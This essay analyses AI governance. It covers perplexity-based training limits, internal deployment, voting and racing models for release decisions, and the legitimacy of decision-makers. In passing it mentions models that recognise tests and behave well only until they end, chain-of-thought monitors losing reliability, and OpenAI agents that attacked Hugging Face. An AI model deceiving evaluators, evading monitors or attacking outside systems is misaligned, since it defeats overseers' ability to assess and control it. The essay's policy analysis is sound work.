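A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To measure perplexity, a developer gives the model text that it hasn't seen before and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, the logarithm of the perplexity is the average of −log p:

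log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

A lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0, and one that gave each a probability of 50% would score about 0.69 if the logarithms are natural, as is usual.

OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%. According to Pachocki, as reported by the Free Press Journal, models that scored below 0.8 gained transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, which had not been obvious in advance. He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

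Perplexity is attractive to anyone who has to decide before training because developers can forecast it fairly well. If low perplexity tends to bring new abilities, developers can agree to stop at a certain score without knowing which abilities a lower score would bring.

Under the proposal, developers would commit to not crossing a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. They could then go on to the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Current monitors are becoming less reliable, partly because models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Pachocki also wants shared norms for evaluating such models and challenging their safety cases by the time anyone first uses them,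 including internally.

Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it would start. Exame points out that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not a ceiling he suggested. Altman backed the idea, but Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no signed agreement and no public response from another developer by the following day. The proposal also doesn't specify who would decide that a milestone had been reached. In his September essay, Pachocki had suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety requirements for continued development. If the developers judged the milestone themselves, they would have the same conflict of interest as they do when deciding on releases.

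Critics quickly found problems with the measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with values of −log p that add up to 90 for each. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.90, while one that splits it into 130 scores 0.69 and looks much closer to a limit. OpenAI employees replied that it isn't hard to adjust for this, which seems right, since one could divide the total by the number of characters instead.

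A more serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training can make the model far more capable without improving its score. Mowshowitz (2026) noticed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set a little beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years, including models that reason at length before they answer. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, which is presumably why he also wants other measurements.

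He also admits that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. As models approach that minimum, smaller gains will correspond to larger increases in intelligence, according to the passage quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Evenly spaced limits would then allow a larger jump in capability at each step.

Zach Stein-Perlman argued in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that a developer could probably worsen a model's perplexity score on purpose while barely weakening the abilities that matter. He would rather cap computing power or make developers wait before deploying a model, because developers held at a perplexity limit could keep improving their methods while they waited. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone isn't enough. Ajeya Cotra of METR was more positive and called perplexity a natural metric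 for setting limits. On balance, perplexity looks more useful as a signal that a model needs closer examination than as the test for allowing it.

### What it costs to keep models inside

If whoever decides on release becomes more cautious, more of the best models will stay inside the companies that make them. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies will deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that hardly any rules govern that use. They worried most that a company might put a misaligned model to work on AI research and lose control of what came out of it, or might keep control and gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing.

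The second outcome could happen without anyone planning a coup. A company could use its best model to speed up its research, then use the better model that results to speed it up further. If it releases none of these models, its rivals, its customers and the government may not realise how far ahead it is. Pachocki similarly worries that projects that used to need thousands of experts will soon need only a few people with a large computer. That would leave fewer people who could refuse to take part in something they think is wrong, or tell a journalist about it.

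Anthropic and OpenAI already have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell, according to sources who spoke to Mills. An Anthropic mathematician has used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can read the proof, but they can't ask the model their own questions. In cybersecurity, this difference between unreleased and public models could leave hospitals and power companies defending themselves with weaker tools than attackers will soon have. Pachocki considers defence against other AI the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but that argument is much weaker if defenders never get to use them.

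One compromise under discussion is to offer the models' abilities through specific products, for example in science or mathematics, without releasing the full models. Business Today reports this option along with the researchers' warning that internal testing and use would still carry risks. The compromise would spread some of the benefits, but the companies would choose who got them.

Outsiders also learn less about an unreleased model. After a release, thousands of people can try to break the model and publish what they find. If the model stays internal, they see only what the developer lets them see. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The behaviour had begun in May. METR's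 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They confirmed that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the report. METR has since said that a full inquiry into an incident like this could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the company, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

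These costs are a good reason to let outside investigators examine internal models, but a much weaker reason to release a model its own developer can't control.

### The case for keeping the decision at release

Release is at least easy to see. A company can't sell a model to millions of people in secret, and the release date sets a clear deadline for getting permission. Internal deployment may have no such date. A few researchers might try the model on a Monday, a whole department by Friday, and a month later it could be writing most of the company's code. The company could plausibly call any of this testing. To enforce a rule on internal deployment, a regulator would need inspectors on the premises, access to the company's records or employees willing to report a breach.

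Many kinds of misuse also depend on release. Before release, a fraudster would have to steal the model or get help from an employee to use it. The number of people who could misuse it may jump from a few thousand to many millions on launch day. Requiring a regulator to approve every internal experiment would delay safety research too, including experiments that might show that a model shouldn't be released.

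Existing law also provides more basis for a decision at release than for an earlier one. Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a developer first makes a model available on the EU market. The Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before that point. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses only internally, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. Lawmakers who wanted to regulate internal deployment would have to write much of the law from scratch.

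Some laws apply before release, but they mostly require developers to report information. Under the EU Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation. California's transparency law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither rule makes developers wait for a response, but both give officials some idea of what is coming, which they would need before they could approve anything.

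The release decision matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights, because no one can recall them afterward. It may soon matter more, because OpenAI expects open models to reach capabilities comparable to those used in the Hugging Face attack. Whoever decides could first require a period of hosted use, when the developer can still fix problems. They should also test the model without its safeguards, because some users will remove them.

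With a hosted model, a decision at release misses more of the danger. The developer can withdraw the model later, and the public version has safeguards that may be switched off in the version the company's own researchers use. Someone who examined only the public version could approve it while a more dangerous version was already running inside the company.

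## What goes wrong when each developer decides alone, and does voting fix it?

A developer can test its model honestly and still make a decision that is bad for everyone else. It may not have to pay for most of the harm, it may be the most optimistic of several developers, or it may be cutting corners to stay ahead of them. One proposed remedy is collective authorisation, in which a body acting for many parties approves or refuses a release under an agreed voting rule. Simple arithmetic shows that this works only in some cases.

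### A loss that falls mostly on other people

Suppose that releasing a model will bring society a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L if it ends in disaster, and that the probability of disaster is q. On average, release is worthwhile when the expected benefit, (1 − q)B, is larger than the expected loss, qL. Rearranging gives a limit on the risk:

q < B/(B + L)

If B is 1 and L is 99, the limit is 1%.

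The developer makes the same calculation using its own gains and losses. Suppose it captures 10% of the benefit as profit but bears only 1% of the loss, because most of the damage would hit hospitals, banks and people who never bought the product. Its limit is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.99), or about 9.2%. If the risk is 5%, release is worth about +0.05 to the developer and −4 to society. The company and a regulator could therefore agree on the risk and still disagree about the release, even if nobody at the company is reckless.

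This result holds only if the developer's share of the benefit is larger than its share of the loss. If the shares were equal, its limit would be the same as society's. If it captured 1% of the benefit and bore 10% of the loss, it would refuse anything riskier than about 0.1% and be far too cautious. Shares like these are plausible. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, and a developer may pay for much of the everyday harm it does. The argument is therefore much stronger for catastrophes, which no company could pay for.

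Liability can lower the developer's limit. If courts made the developer pay 10% of the loss, its limit would be exactly 1%, but the bill would be 9.9, which is 99 times its profit of 0.1. A company with only 3 to lose would go bankrupt first, so its limit would be 0.1/3.1, or about 3.2%. Reputation can also lower the limit. If a disaster would also cost the developer future profits worth 1, its original limit of 9.2% would fall to 4.8%, which is still above 1%.

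Voting doesn't automatically solve this problem either. Seven developers who each accept a risk of up to 9.2% would vote unanimously to release the model with a 5% risk. A collective decision accounts for the losses that developers leave out only if some of the voters bear those losses or answer to people who do.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Bad releases can happen even if every developer cares only about the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes N parties who can each take an action alone. None of them knows the action's true value. Each party's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and each acts if its estimate is above zero.

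If the action is actually harmful, each party will wrongly judge it beneficial with some probability p. The chance that a given party gets it right is 1 − p, and if the errors are independent, the chance that all N get it right is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If seven developers each independently misjudge a harmful system as safe 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 52%. That chance is 10% with one developer, 19% with two and 88% with twenty.

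Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Their example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced them and hadn't, but it took only one person who thought, as Austin did, that a few rabbits would do little harm.

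AI fits this model imperfectly. Each of the seven developers has its own AI system and safeguards, so they aren't all considering the same release, and one developer's release may be safer than another's with the same capability. The fit is best for open weights, because one developer's decision to publish determines the outcome for everyone. With a hosted model, the other six might notice the damage and persuade the seventh to withdraw it. Bostrom and colleagues agree that the curse is milder for actions that can be undone, although undoing them takes resources and the harm may come before anyone notices.

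A developer that knows about the curse can also correct for it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how. A developer's decision to release only matters if nobody else releases. If other, equally sensible developers all decide against release, they must have seen something bad, so the developer should hold back too. But if the others are holding back because of this same reasoning, their restraint is no evidence against release, and the developer should trust its own judgement after all. The post's solution is for each developer to act on a favourable judgement only some of the time.

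If the seven developers think that good and harmful systems are equally likely and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the post's method tells each to release a system it thinks is good only about 37% of the time. The chance that a harmful system gets out drops from 52% to 23%, while a good one stays unreleased about 6% of the time. This is an improvement, but still worse than letting any one of the seven decide for everybody. The method also requires each developer to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and to give up a launch it believes in. According to research the post cites, firms do allow for the winner's curse when they bid in federal auctions, but those firms lose their own money if they don't.

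Bostrom and colleagues point out that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest party decide, would lift the curse, because only one party could then make a mistake. A national licensing authority would do the same for all the developers in its country, ideally with better judgement. But if seven countries each have such an authority, the most optimistic country may allow a release that the other six forbid, so the curse recurs between countries. This is one of the main arguments for an international decision, at least where a release in one country affects all the others.

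### Seven votes

The obvious alternative is for the seven to vote. If four votes are needed to release a system, a harmful one gets out only when at least four of the seven misjudge it. With independent errors of 10%, the probability is:

35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.27%

The numbers 35, 21 and 7 count the ways of choosing which four, five or six voters are wrong. The jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 is based on the same idea. If voters are right more often than not and their errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than any single voter, and it gets more reliable as the group grows.

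Requiring all seven to agree almost eliminates harmful releases. But if each party also wrongly rejects a good system 10% of the time, at least one will block it 52% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic party decides for everyone. They give the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example, although some of those vetoes presumably reflect national interest rather than honest error.

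The last column of the table shows each rule's average loss compared with a perfect decider, if half of all systems are harmful. As before, a harmful release counts as a loss of 99 and a good one as a gain of 1.

| Rule | Harmful system gets out | Good system stays in | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of seven may release | 52% | 1 in 10 million | 25.8 |
| One party decides for all | 10% | 10% | 5.0 |
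| Four of seven must approve | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.14 |
| Five of seven must approve | 0.02% | 2.6% | 0.02 |
| All seven must approve | 1 in 10 million | 52% | 0.26 |

Even when a disaster is 99 times as bad as a success is good, requiring a unanimous vote does worse than requiring a simple majority. Requiring five votes out of seven works best in this case because it prevents nearly all the disasters without blocking many good systems. But if only one system in a hundred were harmful, four votes would do better than five. The right threshold depends on how common harmful systems are, which nobody knows yet.

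People may also vote differently when the rule changes. Under unanimity, a member who thinks a system is harmful can reason that her vote matters only if the other six approve. If six others have independently judged the system favourably, she is probably wrong, so she might as well approve too. On the same assumptions as before, voters who reason this way would let a harmful system through about 6% of the time and block a good one 23% of the time. Both figures are much worse than under a simple majority.

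There is some evidence that people do this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put volunteers in groups of three or six and gave each a private clue about the right answer. When conviction had to be unanimous, many voted for the equivalent of a conviction even though their clue pointed to innocence. Government delegates voting on an AI system would have more at stake and might have instructions from home, so the experiment is only a rough guide to their behavior.

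### When all seven make the same mistake

The results in the table depend on the seven parties erring independently. If they all rely on one test that is misleading 10% of the time, they are all right or all wrong together, and every rule fails 10% of the time. Voting then no longer helps, but the unilateralist's curse also disappears, because no developer is more optimistic than the others.

Developers' errors are probably partly independent and partly shared. Suppose each developer is still wrong about a harmful system 10% of the time, but half of those errors come from a shared test that misleads everyone at once. The chance that at least one developer releases the system falls from 52% to about 35%, but the chance that a majority approves it rises from 0.27% to about 5%. Doubling the number of voters would hardly change that 5%, because they would all have read the same misleading result.

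A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but it does not guarantee that their votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters' errors can still be correlated if they have the same evidence or were trained in the same methods. If one juror believes a lying witness, the others probably do too.

People voting on whether to release an AI system would rely on much of the same evidence. Much of it would come from the system's developer, and the rest from a small number of outside evaluators, who use similar tests and often work with several developers. A model that can recognise a test and behave well until it is over will mislead everyone who relies on that test. The tests may also have the same gaps, since no one can test for an ability they haven't thought of. For example, Pachocki has admitted that OpenAI may not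 be testing for the next abilities he expects.

If the seven voters are developers, they may share a bias too. Bostrom and colleagues note that some parties can't take an action because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the ability to do it. A vote among companies that own frontier models therefore leaves out everyone who thought such models too dangerous to build.

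Shared evidence can even reverse Condorcet's result. Voters who are usually right may be usually wrong about one kind of case, such as models that behave well only during tests. If each of the seven had a 60% chance of wrongly approving such a model, and their errors were otherwise independent, a majority would approve it 71% of the time, compared with 60% for a single voter.

The remedy is to give the voters more varied evidence, which is harder than adding seats. One evaluator could study the model's internal workings, another could hire professional hackers to attack it, and a third could run tests that the developer has never seen. Members could write down their verdicts before hearing anyone else's, so that the record would show how far they had agreed independently. They would still want to talk afterwards, so that a member who had found a serious flaw could tell the others.

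A unanimous verdict would also deserve scrutiny. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that when a court's judges may have been captured by an outside interest, a unanimous verdict can be less trustworthy than one with some dissent. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court. If seven reviewers all approve a model after reading the same file from its developer, their agreement may be due more to the file than to the model itself.

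### Racing

So far we have assumed that the chance a model is harmful is fixed before anyone decides. In a race, the competitors also affect that chance by how much care they take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

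A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the simplest case, in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning goes up by 1/μ times that amount, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, n being the number of teams. The gain and the cost balance when:

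s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would be completely safe, while five would each choose a safety level of 0.4, leaving a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity among the five would cut that chance to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

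| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can work out when cutting safety will help them win. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety when the runner-up is close behind, and the runner-up is usually closer when there are more teams. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. More teams can then make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be weak. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

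An approving body has to know what each model can do, but publishing a ranking may speed up the race between developers. It should probably keep detailed capability results confidential and share what it learns about safety. It could also refuse to approve any system below a minimum level of safety. If every team believed it would enforce this minimum, none could get ahead by going below it, and the most capable team would still win.

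The model is very simple, and its percentages aren't forecasts. It assumes that there is a single winner and that only the winner's AI can do harm. In 2026, however, several developers have had comparable AI models on sale at once, and the attack on Hugging Face involved one that OpenAI never meant to release. But the same basic incentive appears in company policies, in the clauses that allow weaker safeguards if a rival goes first.

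*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes a more pessimistic argument. Suppose two developers each have a system with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that would ruin them both. If one waits, the other will release, so each faces the same 5% risk whatever it does. Each therefore decides based only on the prize. Making the catastrophe ten times worse wouldn't slow either developer down, but it would make more of their releases bad for the world.

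Tan proposes two remedies: making whoever releases an unsafe system liable for both parties' losses, and sharing the prize so that whoever comes second loses less. He admits that nobody could enforce the liability after an existential catastrophe but thinks the threat would still deter developers. That seems optimistic, since they have little reason to fear a penalty they would never have to pay.

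Much depends on whether the rival will go ahead. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two parties can both choose restraint before the race starts. In that model, restraint is stable if the potential catastrophe is bad enough, because each party is willing to hold back as long as the other does. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival won't stop. A collective decision could move developers from Tan's situation to one where restraint is stable, but only if each can be confident that a refusal binds the others too.

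### Timid voters, slow reviews and dissenters who were right

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which parties who can each act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel out the curse. They can share their evidence, allow for the curse in their own estimates, or "comply in action, defy in thought" by accepting a group decision even if they disagree with it.

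The principle does not inherently favour caution. A lone government that vetoed a useful medical model everyone else supported would violate it as much as a lone developer that released a dangerous one. In practice, though, an approving body may be too cautious because of its members' incentives. An official who approves a disastrous system will get the blame, but few people will ever hear about a good system she refused. She bears some of the loss and gets almost none of the benefit, so her risk limit is close to zero. If fear of blame led each of seven officials to independently reject 40% of good systems, a majority would block 29% of them.

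Delaying a release can also lead to deaths. Suppose a model would save 1,000 people a month by speeding up medical research, and a review takes three months. During the review, 3,000 people would die whom the model would have saved. If the review guards against a catastrophe that would kill 10 million, it has to lower the probability of that catastrophe by only 0.03 percentage points to make up for those deaths. If the worst plausible accident would kill 10,000, the review would have to lower the probability by 30 points, which hardly any review could do. Delay is therefore a good objection to long reviews of models with limited dangers, but a weak one when a model could cause a global catastrophe.

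Waiting may be right even when the risk is below the limit, because the formula compares releasing now only with never releasing. With B = 1, L = 99 and a 0.5% risk, immediate release is worth 0.5 on average. If a short delay reduced the benefit by 5% but allowed a test that showed for certain whether the system was dangerous, waiting would be worth about 0.95. Real tests are much less reliable, and if a test revealed nothing, the delay would only reduce the benefit.

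The objection from history is the hardest to answer. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, lists people who did much good by defying those around them. They include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The post argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, that a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further, and that anyone who wants to stop something should have to show what harm it would do.

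Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, writing that it isn't clear the world would have been better off if everyone had followed their principle. But they suggest that we may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones, or that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas also suggested that humanity may just have been lucky. Its many gambles on new science were in a sense one big bet, and winning it doesn't prove that the bet was wise.

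I think *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the best way to limit the principle. Many institutions already expect individuals to be overconfident. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite a hint of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Most start-ups fail, but society gains from letting people try. The curse matters most where no later check will catch the mistake, and Armstrong lists rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. He thought that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would fit all three categories. By this reasoning, a collective decision is easy to justify for releasing the weights of a model that could help start a pandemic, but hard to justify for releasing a slightly better hosted chatbot.

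A vote on release also leaves more room for dissent than the historical examples suggest. Semmelweis needed to be free to argue and to try his method on his own ward, where the death rate showed he was right. A developer that loses a vote could likewise publish its case and run a small trial with partners before applying again. Petrov's dissent helped prevent something irreversible, so his example fits poorly with an argument against caution.

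Daniel Ellsberg's case is harder. In 1971 he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and nobody could take them back once the newspapers had them. Most of the others with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote might have gone the other way if it had included the American public, who had the most to gain from knowing what was in the papers.

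## Who has a right to a say?

Whether a vote would have stopped Ellsberg depends on who gets to vote, and probability theory can't determine who should. Seven excellent judges might make fewer mistakes about AI than any parliament, but everyone else could still ask what right the judges had to decide.

Whether someone has the right to make a decision is separate from whether the decision turns out well. Suppose a surgeon saves a patient's life with an operation she had refused. The surgeon was right about the medicine, but the decision was the patient's. Likewise, a developer could release a model that turns out to be harmless and very useful without having had any right to take that risk on everyone else's behalf.

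*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. The popularity of a company or regulator therefore doesn't establish whether it has the right to rule. Normative legitimacy gives people a reason to comply even with decisions they disagree with. If a legitimate regulator refuses to license a good model, the developer should appeal or campaign for a new rule rather than release the model anyway.

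### Everyone whom a decision affects

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political theorists Fung and Gray describe people whose lives are profoundly affected by a state they cannot influence democratically, because its democracy is organized by territory. A hospital manager in Nairobi is in this position if an American model can break into the hospital's computers.

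The principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what is decided. Releasing a model may affect the whole world, while withholding it may affect mainly the developer and its potential customers, so nobody could list the voters until the vote was over. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he accepts that this leads to one worldwide electorate that votes on everything. He thinks including people with nothing at stake does no harm, because they would vote at random and make no difference to the result. But he grants that such a democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people care so little about strangers.

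A worldwide vote on publishing the weights of a model that could help someone start a pandemic would be less absurd than one on parking charges in Leeds, because the disease would spread across borders. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it defeats the principle's purpose, which was to set the boundaries between groups of voters.

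It is also unclear whether everyone should have an equal say. Some theorists want everyone affected to have equal influence, while others want influence in proportion to each person's stake. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* finds the proportional version a better fit if the point of democracy is to add up people's interests. Suppose that if a system were released, 90 people would each gain 1 and another 10 would each lose 20. The release would win an equal vote by 90 to 10 but lose by 200 to 90 if votes were weighted by stakes. Weighting protects the minority here, but somebody has to measure the stakes, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own. The two versions give similar results when a release could cause a catastrophe that might kill anyone, because each voter's life is at stake.

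A narrower rule gives a say only to people whom a decision coerces. A government that refuses a licence coerces the developer, so the developer has a claim to be heard. Releasing a system coerces nobody, so the hospital manager in Nairobi would have no such claim, however much danger the release put her in. The rule is therefore a poor one for decisions about risk.

### Consent to risk

Many people think it is wrong to expose someone to serious danger for your own purposes without asking them, even if nothing bad happens. This idea is behind much of the anger at AI developers. When the Future of Life Institute announced a public statement on superintelligence in 2025, it complained that companies were pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without "broad public consent" (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

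A right to refuse any risk would rule out ordinary life if taken literally. Anyone who drives to the shops slightly endangers every pedestrian on the way and can't ask them all first. Asking everyone about an AI release would not help much either, because if each of the world's eight billion people had only a one-in-a-million chance of saying no, about 8,000 would refuse. Requiring unanimous consent would therefore block every release, even those that nearly everyone wanted.

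Compensation is a possible substitute for giving people a say. We let people drive partly because they carry insurance that pays those they injure. But insurers cannot compensate people after a disaster that bankrupts the insurers or kills the people they owe.

Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) suggests a more workable standard. Everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but others may override a person's right if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian accepts some danger from cars and in return gets ambulances, deliveries and the chance to drive. AI releases don't always meet this standard. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies based in China, for example, so people there share the risk of a pandemic or a cyberattack while getting fewer of the benefits. Anthropic may have good security reasons for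 refusing, but the refusal makes the exchange of risks less fair.

A fair procedure is the best alternative when individual consent is impossible. Someone who has seen the evidence, made her objection, received an answer and then lost the vote has less to complain about than someone nobody asked. How much procedure a release needs probably depends on how bad its worst plausible outcome is, and a slightly better chatbot may need none.

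People who are not yet born cannot take part in any procedure, although some releases could affect them more than anyone alive. Parents can speak for their children because they know and love them, but Goodin shows that this bond weakens quickly over the generations. If each person has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, someone living today will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, each with 1,024 ancestors in ours. (Goodin gives the figure as 256, apparently by mistake.) Nobody feels much personal responsibility for a distant descendant shared with so many others.

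Goodin therefore wants to protect future people through public policy, for example by a commissioner who can complain when a government neglects its legal duties to them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise and review but not veto. Goodin also argues that a majority today has no right to take away its successors' power to govern themselves. This is a reason to take special care with releases that nobody can reverse. But concern for future people doesn't always favour caution, because they would also inherit the cures and wealth that a good model might bring.

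### Testing a board, a government and a committee

Buchanan and Keohane wanted a standard for judging bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) as the world is now. They reject the view that an institution is legitimate whenever states have agreed to it, because a government that abuses its own citizens has no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. They also reject global democracy as a requirement, since there is no worldwide political community to practise it. Their own standard combines several tests:

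- **Consent:** democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to agree to the institution.
- **Minimal moral acceptability:** it does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it provides something valuable that no feasible alternative would provide much better.
- **Integrity:** its conduct broadly matches its stated procedures and goals.
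- **Openness to challenge:** outsiders can get the information they need to judge it, and can contest its goals and whom it answers to.

The more of these tests an institution meets, the stronger its claim, though a flawed institution may still deserve support if the alternatives are worse. The tests don't quite fit a company or a national government, but they are still relevant because both now make decisions that put people worldwide at risk.

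The board of an AI developer fails the consent test most clearly. Shareholders elect directors and customers accept terms of service, but the hospital in Nairobi may have done neither. A defender could argue that governments consent when they leave release decisions to companies, as the White House did in the September accord, but that is only one government's consent, and foreigners had no part in giving it.

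The board does best on comparative benefit because it knows the model well and can act within hours. It also passes this test as long as there is no competent regulator to decide instead. On integrity its record is mixed. OpenAI shelved a model after its own tests went badly, which is what its rules are for. But outsiders can't put much trust in procedures that a company can rewrite shortly before they apply.

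Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who arouses suspicion by refusing to let a mechanic inspect the car. Anthropic has allowed a similar inspection by giving METR's staff access to its systems. That is real progress, but accountability also requires standards and someone who can penalize breaches of them. METR can embarrass Anthropic's board, but the people endangered by a release have no power to remove its directors.

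The events at OpenAI in November 2023 show how little power a board may have even inside its own company. The directors dismissed Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, published on a philosophy website, argues that the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy. Another explanation is that the employees had a lot of money at stake and Microsoft had offered them jobs. A board with a perfect public mandate might have lost too, so the episode is better evidence that the board lacked power than that it lacked the right to decide.

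An elected national government has a much better claim to decide for its own citizens, who can vote it out. But those citizens can't vote on AI alone. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, guessed that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash in the American elections of November 2026. He also thought government policy on AI was massively out of step with what voters said they wanted.

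Foreigners cannot vote, so a democratic government answers to its own people and not to everyone its decisions harm. Buchanan and Keohane consider this a deep flaw of existing democracies. The US order of June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 is almost a textbook example, because the people it targeted had no representation in the government that issued it. The US government also does badly on openness while its detailed framework for reviewing models remains secret. China's government fails a more basic test because its citizens did not elect it, but it could still do real good by stopping a dangerous release.

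A national regulator could partly fix this by using the "notice and comment" procedure of American administrative law to hear from people abroad. Under this procedure, an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and responds to the important ones. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting it for global institutions. People abroad would get a response to their important comments, but they would still have no way to punish the agency for ignoring their views.

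An intergovernmental committee would give more foreigners a voice, but only through their governments. Delegates from a dictatorship represent its rulers and perhaps not its public. Limiting the committee to democracies would solve this but exclude China, which has 1.4 billion people and some of the leading developers. Poor countries might also have little choice about joining. Buchanan and Keohane make this point about the WTO, which a small state can't stay out of without serious harm to itself. If only members could get the best medical models, consent to the committee would be no more voluntary than joining the WTO.

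A great power's veto would raise a problem of integrity. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution undermines its claim to legitimacy if its decision procedures keep it from pursuing its main goals. They cite as a possible case the UN Security Council's failure to stop mass violations of human rights. A committee set up to stop dangerous releases would have the same defect if each country with the most dangerous models could veto a decision to refuse release.

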